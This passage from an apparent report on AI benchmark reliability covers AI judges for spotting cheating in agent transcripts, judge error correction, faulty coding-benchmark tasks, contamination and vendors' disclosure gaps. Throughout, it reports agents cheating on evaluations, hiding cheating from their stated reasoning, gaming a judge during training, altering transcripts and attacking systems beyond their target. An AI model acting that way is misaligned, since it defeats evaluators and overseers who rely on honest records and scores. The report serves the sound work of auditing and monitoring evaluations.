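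The two models also failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered many theories, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In a game based on mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The replays make these explanations look more certain than they are. Some of the apparent indecision may have been forgetting caused by ARC Prize's generic harness. GPT-5.5 also returned no reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that asked for more explanation, so the reasoning it analysed comes from different runs than the official score.

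### How auditors search thousands of transcripts

The 1,518 Dreadnode transcripts averaged 111 messages each, so nobody can read them all carefully in a short time. Reading a random sample works well for finding common problems. If 15.4% of runs are cheated passes, as in the Dreadnode baseline, a sample of 30 transcripts will almost certainly include one. But if the rate is 0.3%, someone who reads 100 transcripts has a 74% chance of finding none.

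Auditors therefore use AI judges to search every transcript and people to check what the judges find. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a typical system:

1. A judge receives the full transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
2. It reports any cheating it finds, gives its confidence from 1 to 10, and cites the messages that a person should check.
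3. Three judges do this independently, and CAISI keeps the cases in which their average confidence is at least 5.
4. People verify each reported case of successful cheating.

CAISI found it best to start with judges that flagged too much, since people can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that no judge flags. False alarms fell once the judges were given the intended solution, and again once the task prompts stated the rules clearly.

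Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as a single search for flag files at step 200. So they added a program that looked for suspicious text, including competition names in web searches and commands that read flag files. The program could not distinguish a forbidden command from the same command used legitimately in an attack on the target. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case in context, and a person settled the cases that remained. METR also combines AI judges, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review each flagged run before changing a score.

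### How often are the judges wrong?

An AI judge's error rate can be very high. *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether AI agents follow the policies they are given, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 207 cases. The reviewers agreed with each other almost perfectly and found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge reported them in 77%. The published counts imply that the judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 of the 165 clean cases, so only about a quarter of the cases it flagged were real violations.

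Agreement between judges can be misleading too. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants tempting shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled a small set of cases. The judges had agreed on 23 of these, but the human label differed from theirs in 5. The judges' overall error rate is probably lower, because the labelled cases were mostly difficult ones. But two judges can make the same mistake, and averaging their verdicts won't remove it.

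An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of the defects that AI judges miss in customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a measured miss rate to adjust the reported result instead of merely printing it alongside. The standard correction is:

true rate = (*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Here *f* is the share of runs the judge flags, *a* is the share of cheating runs it catches, and *b* is the share of clean runs it flags by mistake. Suppose a judge flags 5% of runs, catches 20% of cheating runs, and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. The true cheating rate is then 0.03/0.18, or about 17%, more than three times the share the judge flagged.

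The correction works badly when *a* and *b* are close together. For the judge in *PROBE*, they are 90% and 73%, so an error of five points in the share of runs flagged would change the corrected rate by 29 points.

Evaluators also have to measure a judge's error rates on transcripts similar to the ones it will score. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's errors depend on the transcripts it reads, so error rates measured on one agent generally don't apply to another. For example, the Dreadnode judge has trouble with long transcripts, so an agent that takes more steps would appear to cheat less. The paper's argument is mathematical, and its proposed method still needs testing with real judges.

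People can correct for the judge's errors by reading a random sample of each agent's transcripts, including some that the judge cleared. Suppose 1,000 runs passed, the judge flagged 100 of them, and people confirmed that 60 of those involved cheating. They also read a random 100 of the 900 cleared transcripts and found 3 cases of cheating. That suggests about 27 of the 900 involved cheating, so the best estimate is 87 cheated passes instead of 60. Because the sample contained only 3 cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 135. An evaluator can also include a few tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. Any pass on one of these must be illegitimate, so the evaluator can use those passes to test the judge.

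A judge becomes less reliable when its verdicts are used as a training signal. In *PROBE*, the judge helped reward a model for provoking violations in other agents. During training, the violations the judge reported in one category rose from 133 to 302. A fixed rule that checked for the same violation confirmed none of them, so the model had apparently learned to provoke false alarms.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

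The reasoning in a transcript is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. If a transcript shows a model considering whether an action would break the rules and then taking it, an auditor has good evidence that the model recognised the problem. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven runs under the severe prompt in which the model referred to the rule against cheating and then cheated.

The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model did not cheat. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides how much to write at each step. This shows that the record is incomplete, not that the model wrote something false. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the cheating in either case.

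Asking the model afterwards is not reliable either. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI therefore combines an AI monitor with manual review of the transcripts, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Outside evaluators may not get a model's reasoning. AISI did not have full access to it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and left both models out of that part of its analysis. METR got GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning through a special arrangement with OpenAI. It signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Most people who test the model through the API can't repeat METR's analysis of the raw reasoning.

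Tool calls are usually better evidence than reasoning, because the harness records what the agent did regardless of how the model explains it. But an auditor can trust that record only as far as the system that keeps it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. OpenAI says that the logs its graders and monitors read were unaffected, so an auditor should ask which system recorded a transcript and whether the agent could tamper with it.

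METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. It also credits OpenAI with not training the model to remove bad intentions from its reasoning, which could have taught it to hide them. If a later model's transcripts look much cleaner, the model may have stopped cheating or may have become better at avoiding detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary pre-release test can distinguish between these explanations, because doing so depends on knowing how the developer trained and monitored the model.

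## Can the tasks, the grading and the computing set-up be trusted?

An agent can do correct work and still fail a test because the evaluator made a mistake. The instructions may leave out something that the tests require, the test machine may run out of memory, or the grader may accept only one of several right answers. Mistakes can also give an agent credit for unfinished work. In 2026, audits of three popular coding benchmarks found serious faults in a sixth to a third of their tasks.

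### Faults in 28 of 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. People and language models reviewed them before release, and testers looked for ways to exploit them. Within months, its public issue trackers contained more than 50 open reports of defects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the tasks and found that 28 needed repair. Some had more than one fault:

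- **Instructions and tests that disagree (16 tasks):** in one database task, the tests required the agent to leave a file unchanged to the last byte, but the instructions didn't mention this.
- **Drift (12 tasks):** the task relied on software packages, web pages or online services that changed after release.
- **Environment (8 tasks):** the test machine had too little memory, disk space or time for a correct solution to run reliably.

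The audit used three AI agents. One gathered the task files, old transcripts and user reports. A second diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. A third challenged that diagnosis and ran the reference solution, a known correct answer that fails if something the task relies on has changed. The maintainers made the final decision. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI auditors missed 8 faulty tasks and flagged about 35, of which the maintainers repaired 20. These figures may overstate the auditors' accuracy, since their proposals helped determine which tasks the maintainers repaired.

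The repairs had very uneven effects. The pass rates below are averages over the agents tested.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | What the maintainers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% | Instructions, environment, tests and resource limits |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% | Tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% | Instructions and memory limit |
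| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% | Instructions and tests |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% | Reference solution |

The first five tasks account for 63% of all the change in pass rates. On these tasks, the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Pass rates fell on ten tasks, mostly by amounts small enough to be chance. The biggest fall was on overfull-hbox, where the old tests had accepted wrong answers because a broken environment left the tests with nothing to compare them with.

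Together, the 28 changes raised the average score on the full benchmark by about 4.2 points. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gain, 12.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones they could rarely solve anyway.

The ranking of the 19 agents changed much less. Its Spearman correlation between the two versions is 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. If *d* is the number of places an agent moved and *n* the number of agents, then:

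*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

For 19 agents, a *ρ* of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. None moved more than three.

There is more than one way to repair a task whose instructions and tests disagree. Z.ai, the developer of GLM, had already published a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it changed the instructions to match the tests. This can make a task easier by giving away part of the solution. The maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct answer.

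### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster gave each task exactly the recommended memory and stopped the container as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's computing provider tolerated short overruns.

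Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. It published exact error rates for three of them:

| Memory and processor limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources helped the agent solve more tasks by letting it install large software packages or run demanding tests that a tighter limit had ruled out. Between the triple limit and no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain.

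Resource limits can favour one model over another. When the task is to fit a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of Python packages, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Both approaches are valid, but the evaluator's choice of machine determines which one passes.

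The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed, but didn't formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because its API was slower when busy.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators document and match their set-ups. That threshold is low for scores based on one run per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that such scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Differences between machines add to that variation.

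Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve.

### How more time closed a harness gap

Over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running the same OpenAI models in Codex and in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own simple harness, and then extending the time limit up to 32 times.

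| Model | Codex's lead at the standard limit | Codex's lead with up to 32 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | About 20 points | Almost none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | About 30 points | About 5 points |

Buchanan, Linderman and Ré reported in an earlier abstract that the largest gap was 29.9 points and that more time closed it. In the later, more precise results, the gap closed for the larger model and shrank by about five sixths for the smaller one. Most of Codex's advantage was speed, since GPT-5.4 could solve nearly as many tasks in Terminus-2 as in Codex but often needed longer than the benchmark allowed.

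The models' settings probably made the time limit matter more. In both harnesses, the OpenAI models ran at the highest reasoning effort, which tends to produce long reasoning. A lower setting might have narrowed the gap without extra time, though it might also have led to more wrong answers.

Speed matters to customers, so a time limit is a legitimate part of a test. But the time a model takes also depends on how quickly the company serving it responds, which can vary from day to day. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should check whether more time changes the result.

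The maintainers have since acted on both findings. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set memory and processor limits, and gave every task eight hours. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time. One exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including 2 with public solutions and 2 that every recent model solved every time.

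### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the result of an audit. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

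- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for behaviour that nobody asked for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
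- **Other faults (5.1%)** fit neither description.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the 362 problems outside that group may contain more. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that and 100% might have had nothing to do with coding ability.

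OpenAI's other reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many developers train models on. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software.

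OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much of them. Each of the three models reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and the exact code change when given only the task's identifier.

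This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks they represent. A model might also have been able to solve a task without remembering it. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, because contamination could make rivals look better on it. But OpenAI's evidence included its own model, and anyone can read the faulty tests.

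Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. If a narrow test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, a model that remembers the name from its training data can outscore a model that is better at programming.

### The replacement had the same problem

Five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those to be broken (27% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34%).

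The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to meet an unstated requirement. Others may come from weak tests that accept an incomplete fix. The engineers judged this the most common fault, at 9.4% of the benchmark, but the AI investigators found it in only 4.1%. An auditor who looks only at failed runs would miss this fault, because the affected runs pass.

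Answers can also leak during a run. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's passes on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

### Cursor's code in Grok 4.5's training data

A company can also contaminate its own private benchmark. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as the company's first model since acquiring Cursor. SpaceXAI had trained the model with Cursor, which has its own benchmark, CursorBench.

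Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally been in the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor wrote that "the exact impact is unclear". Cursor left the model's CursorBench score out of that announcement, but the caption on another Cursor page lists CursorBench among the model's results. Cursor removed the data for future models and began to update the benchmark.

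The snapshot of the code in Grok 4.5's training data may have been older than the fixes that CursorBench asks for. In that case, the model would have been familiar with the code but not the solutions. If some tasks involve code written after the snapshot, Cursor could compare the model's lead over its rivals on those tasks with its lead on the rest. Outsiders can't do this because the training data and benchmark are both private.

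Cursor's own model does not rank first on the updated benchmark, CursorBench 4.0. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a score of 46.3% for it and 51.8% for Claude Fable 5.1.

### AI graders and simulated users

Unit tests can't grade an essay or a conversation, so many evaluators give the task, the answer and a set of marking rules to a second model. The experiment with 12 versions of a safety grader's prompt showed that the grader's instructions can change its verdicts substantially. The choice of model also matters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets, and found that AI graders could replace people only some of the time and that their quality varied with the prompt.

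The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. If 95% of answers are acceptable, a grader that accepts everything agrees with a perfect one 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The grader that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. In the Terminal-Bench audit, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on whether to flag 79 of the 89 tasks, or 89%. They would agree on about 51% by chance, so their kappa was 0.77.

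Because AI graders can make the same mistakes, an evaluator also needs human verdicts. People disagree with each other too, so a model shouldn't have to match one person more closely than another person would. Calderon and colleagues offer a test of whether a model can justifiably replace a human annotator, which requires only a modest number of human-labelled examples.

Human labels can correct an AI grader's average, just as they can correct a count of cheating runs. Suppose the grader accepts 84% of 5,000 answers. People have also marked 500 of those answers and accepted 78%, while the grader accepted 83% of the same 500. The grader's acceptance rate is 5 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 79%.

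When the model under test is very strong, this correction saves less work than it seems to. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that models are biased in their own favour when used as judges. Hardt adds that once the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is no more useful than doubling the number of human labels. In this example, the AI grader's 5,000 verdicts would help no more than another 500 human verdicts. If the true rate is about 79%, those extra 500 would reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.3.

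Some tests also use a model to play the user, for example a customer who wants to change a booking. An agent can fail because the simulated customer left out the booking number, or pass because the simulated customer gave information that a real one would have kept back. Changing the model that plays the customer changes the test, even if the written task stays the same. An evaluator can check for these problems by reading a sample of conversations and repeating some tasks with a different simulated user.

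### Can a ranking be right if the scores are wrong?

Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they often hold on new data when scores don't. The best evidence comes from image recognition. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 experiment that built a new test set for ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Hardt cites another experiment that used deliberately messy images from the web and produced the same ranking.

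The Terminal-Bench repairs fit this pattern. A simple model shows why it can happen, and when it can't. Suppose agent *i*'s published score is:

*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b* + *e*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the score it would get on a sound benchmark, *b* is an error that affects every agent equally, and *e*ᵢ is an error specific to that agent. When we compare two agents, *b* cancels out:

*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ) + (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ)

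Many of Terminal-Bench's faults belonged to *b*, since a test that rejects valid solutions hurts every agent that finds one. But some of the error was specific to particular agents. Between the two versions of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places. Part of that may be chance, since the two versions needed separate runs.

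An error of 7 points matters a great deal when comparing the top agents, though it hardly matters when one agent scores 35% and another 80%. Snorkel AI lists the ten best entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at between 77.3% and 84.7%, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points that overlap heavily. A rank correlation of 0.958 over 19 agents is little help in choosing between the first and the fourth, because a wide range of agents keeps the correlation high.

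Contamination mostly belongs to *e*ᵢ, because each company trains on different data. Hardt recognises this and doesn't expect the old stability to carry over to language models in general. A model may do well only because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that existing benchmarks, even those meant to test similar skills, ranked models in contradictory ways. They propose giving every model the same extra training for the benchmark before testing it. That measures a model's potential more than its performance as released, and outsiders often can't train closed models.

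Epoch AI, by contrast, found that benchmarks' rankings largely agree. Both findings can be true, because nearly any benchmark will rank this year's best model above a weak one from two years ago, while the order of closely matched models varies between benchmarks.

Even with a perfect ranking, a buyer or regulator can't tell whether the top model is good enough. Koyejo compares a benchmark that ranks models well to a compass, which points developers in the right direction. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs something more like a certificate, and that requires the score itself to be right.

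Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, is mainly concerned with this second use. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. His proposed rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with:

- the results of manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed;
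- any requirements that the tests enforce but the instructions don't state;
- the steps taken to limit leaks, and the remaining uncertainty;
- a separate score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra applies the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. He criticises OpenAI for announcing how many faulty tasks its two audits found without releasing a label for each task. With those labels, anyone could recalculate old scores on the sound tasks and see whether the ranking changed. Buchanan and colleagues did publish this information, so readers can check the claim that the ranking barely moved.

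The Terminal-Bench result makes Ganhotra's rule less urgent for a rough ranking of very different agents, but supports it for close comparisons and for any decision that depends on the score itself. One risk of the rule is that future models may train on the public list of hidden requirements and pick up hints from it. Benchmark makers can reduce this risk by correcting a hidden requirement before they publish it, so that the hint no longer helps.

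Repairs also make old scores harder to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to deal with this. If the first number changes, evaluators must rerun the agents. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved outputs, and if only the third changes, the old scores still count. A score reported without the full version number could therefore come from a different test.

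## What must be disclosed today, and what do outside evaluators get to see?

AI companies largely decide for themselves how much to publish about the set-up behind a benchmark score. The main AI laws cover documentation and severe risks, but none prescribes a standard record of the harness. Outside evaluators sometimes see far more than the public does, including a model's private reasoning, but the company has a say in what the evaluators can publish.

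### Four launches in one week

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week in early September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the benchmark tables in their announcements. All four companies reported a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks: 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The top three scores are less than two tasks apart. Each company also tested its own model under conditions it only partly disclosed, so Marie warns against ranking the models by these scores.

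Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives one reason for the model's lower score. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts of failed runs and found that the model had sometimes done more than the task required, such as checking its inputs for errors. The hidden tests then rejected solutions at least as good as the reference. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this affected, and the same tests may have rejected good work from the other three models.

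The companies took most of their rivals' scores in these tables from other sources instead of running the tests themselves. According to Marie, Google took DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench scores from public leaderboards and, unless it noted otherwise, used the rivals' own published results for the other tests. Meta combined its own runs with scores from leaderboards and rivals' announcements. Anthropic also used mostly published results and leaderboards, but ran some of the tests itself.

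Marie infers from repeated numbers that OpenAI also copied some scores, and Anthropic's system card supports this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table lists 42.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.3% for Claude Opus 5. Those scores come from Anthropic's own runs, while the public leaderboard listed 44.5% and 51.8%.

Marie doesn't object to quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test is the same. It can even be fairer than rerunning a rival's model in a set-up that doesn't suit it. But the comparison is unfair if a company gives its new model the latest harness, the highest effort setting and a careful search for the best configuration, then uses older or less carefully obtained results for other companies' models.

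The same model can also have very different scores in two companies' tables:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, can be scored with or without partial credit. Anthropic reports 75.4% with it and 39.6% without it. Meta reports 68.3%, which matches neither, so the choice of scoring method alone doesn't explain the gap. On AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 leads in both companies' tables, but the scores in Meta's table are about twice as high, so comparing one model's score from Anthropic's table with another's from Meta's would be meaningless.

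### What Anthropic discloses for each benchmark

The level of detail in Anthropic's system card varies considerably. By default, Anthropic ran the models at maximum reasoning effort with standard sampling settings and averaged five attempts, but the other details depend on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Harness | Attempts per task | Changes to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Not named | 5 | None mentioned |
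| DeepSWE | Not named | 5 | None mentioned |
| FrontierSWE | The benchmark maker's own | 5 | None mentioned |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Code in "bare" mode | 10 or 15 | None mentioned |
| ProgramBench | mini-swe-agent | 5 by default | Dropped 34 of 200 tasks and the time limit |
| CritPt (physics) | Not named | 16 | Corrected 31 of 71 questions |

The Terminal-Bench entry is the best of these. Anthropic reports the harness, effort setting, number of attempts and standard error, then compares its results for two older models with those on the public leaderboard. The differences of 0.5 and 2.5 points are small enough to be due to chance, which is good evidence that Anthropic's set-up is similar to the leaderboard's.

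The same entry lists separate scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 (60.9%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (55.8%), which have identical weights. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, which probably account for much of the gap.

The SWE-bench Pro entry is much weaker. Anthropic leaves out the harness and doesn't say whether the agent had network access or could read the project's later history. Cursor had already found that an earlier Claude model retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes on this benchmark, so the new score of 81.2% could include many such passes. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted cheating on any of the benchmarks in the table. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions on many subjects, it does publish a blocklist, presumably of websites where the model might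 find the answers.

Some of Anthropic's most useful disclosures count against its own results. Anthropic warns that the model's training data may include some of the recent mathematics papers used to build the ArXivMath test. On FrontierCode, which penalises unrequested changes to other files, Claude Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort because it made more of these changes at higher settings. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these changes, but it reported scores from runs without that instruction.

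The choice of effort level still complicates the FrontierCode comparison. Anthropic compares Claude Fable 5.1 at medium effort (63.6%) with Claude Fable 5 at a much higher setting (64.9%). Choosing each model's best setting after the test can make both scores slightly too high, for the same reason that testing 27 versions of a model can. Anthropic also plots the scores at other effort levels, so readers can check the choice.

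Even detailed disclosures can contain mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June. Two days later, it corrected the effort setting for one result from "max" to "high" and changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It listed both corrections in a dated changelog. Without the changelog, a reader with the old copy would have no way to know that the configuration was wrong.

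### OpenAI's headline numbers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opens with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness there. The 99.9% is the Provider Adapter result. The same model at the same effort setting scored 54.8% in the Standard harness.

The announcement also describes a new safety test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks systems outside its target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. OpenAI doesn't make clear there whether Astra also ran without the safeguards. If Astra had them, the comparison would mix the effects of the new model and the safeguards. The 0% rate is also weaker evidence if the test had few runs.

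The 48% may also be the baseline missing from OpenAI's earlier claim that production settings can reduce break-ins more than 100-fold. If both figures come from the same test, the rate fell from 48% to less than about 0.5%. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether the test was the same.

OpenAI also reports that tasks on the Mind2Web web-browsing benchmark now finish 1.9 times as fast. That figure fairly describes what a customer gains by switching, but because OpenAI updated the Codex harness at the same time as the model, it doesn't show how much faster the model is on its own.

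### When a second model answers

Claude Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and outside evaluators had to decide how to count those answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes three approaches:

- **Artificial Analysis** counted the second model's answers and published a blended score.
- **Vals AI** published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.
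- **Agents' Last Exam**, a test of long professional tasks, found that the model refused about 35% of tasks. Its evaluators made a separate comparison on the tasks that the fallback had not touched.

On Agents' Last Exam, the switch sometimes happened mid-task, and the service recorded it in a separate log event rather than in the reply. An evaluator who saved only the replies would not have known that a second model had written part of the work.

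In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes OpenAI's caveat that the Claude result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. If those tasks were unusually hard, leaving them out raised Claude's score and narrowed the reported gap.

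### Who publishes system prompts?

Anthropic began publishing the main system prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, but not the tool descriptions. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after the first of its 2025 incidents. OpenAI's Codex is open source, so anyone can read the instructions that ship with it, but OpenAI's server also controls a system message.

In each case, the public can see only part of what reaches the model. A product's published prompt may also differ from the one used in a benchmark. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

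### Surveys of disclosure

Systematic surveys suggest these gaps are common. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they identified the benchmark, harness, model settings, cost and types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four on simpler question-and-answer benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the container image used for the test environment. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are approximate.

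*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 agent products. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card written for the agent and not just for the underlying model.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the indicators don't concern evaluation, so a high score doesn't mean a company's benchmark results are easy to check.

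### What leaderboards require

Leaderboard hosts can require more disclosure than the law does, because they can refuse to list a result. Their rules differ mainly in who runs the test and what evidence the host checks.

| Leaderboard | Who produces the result | What the host checks |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Verified | ARC Prize | Runs the model or the submitted code itself |
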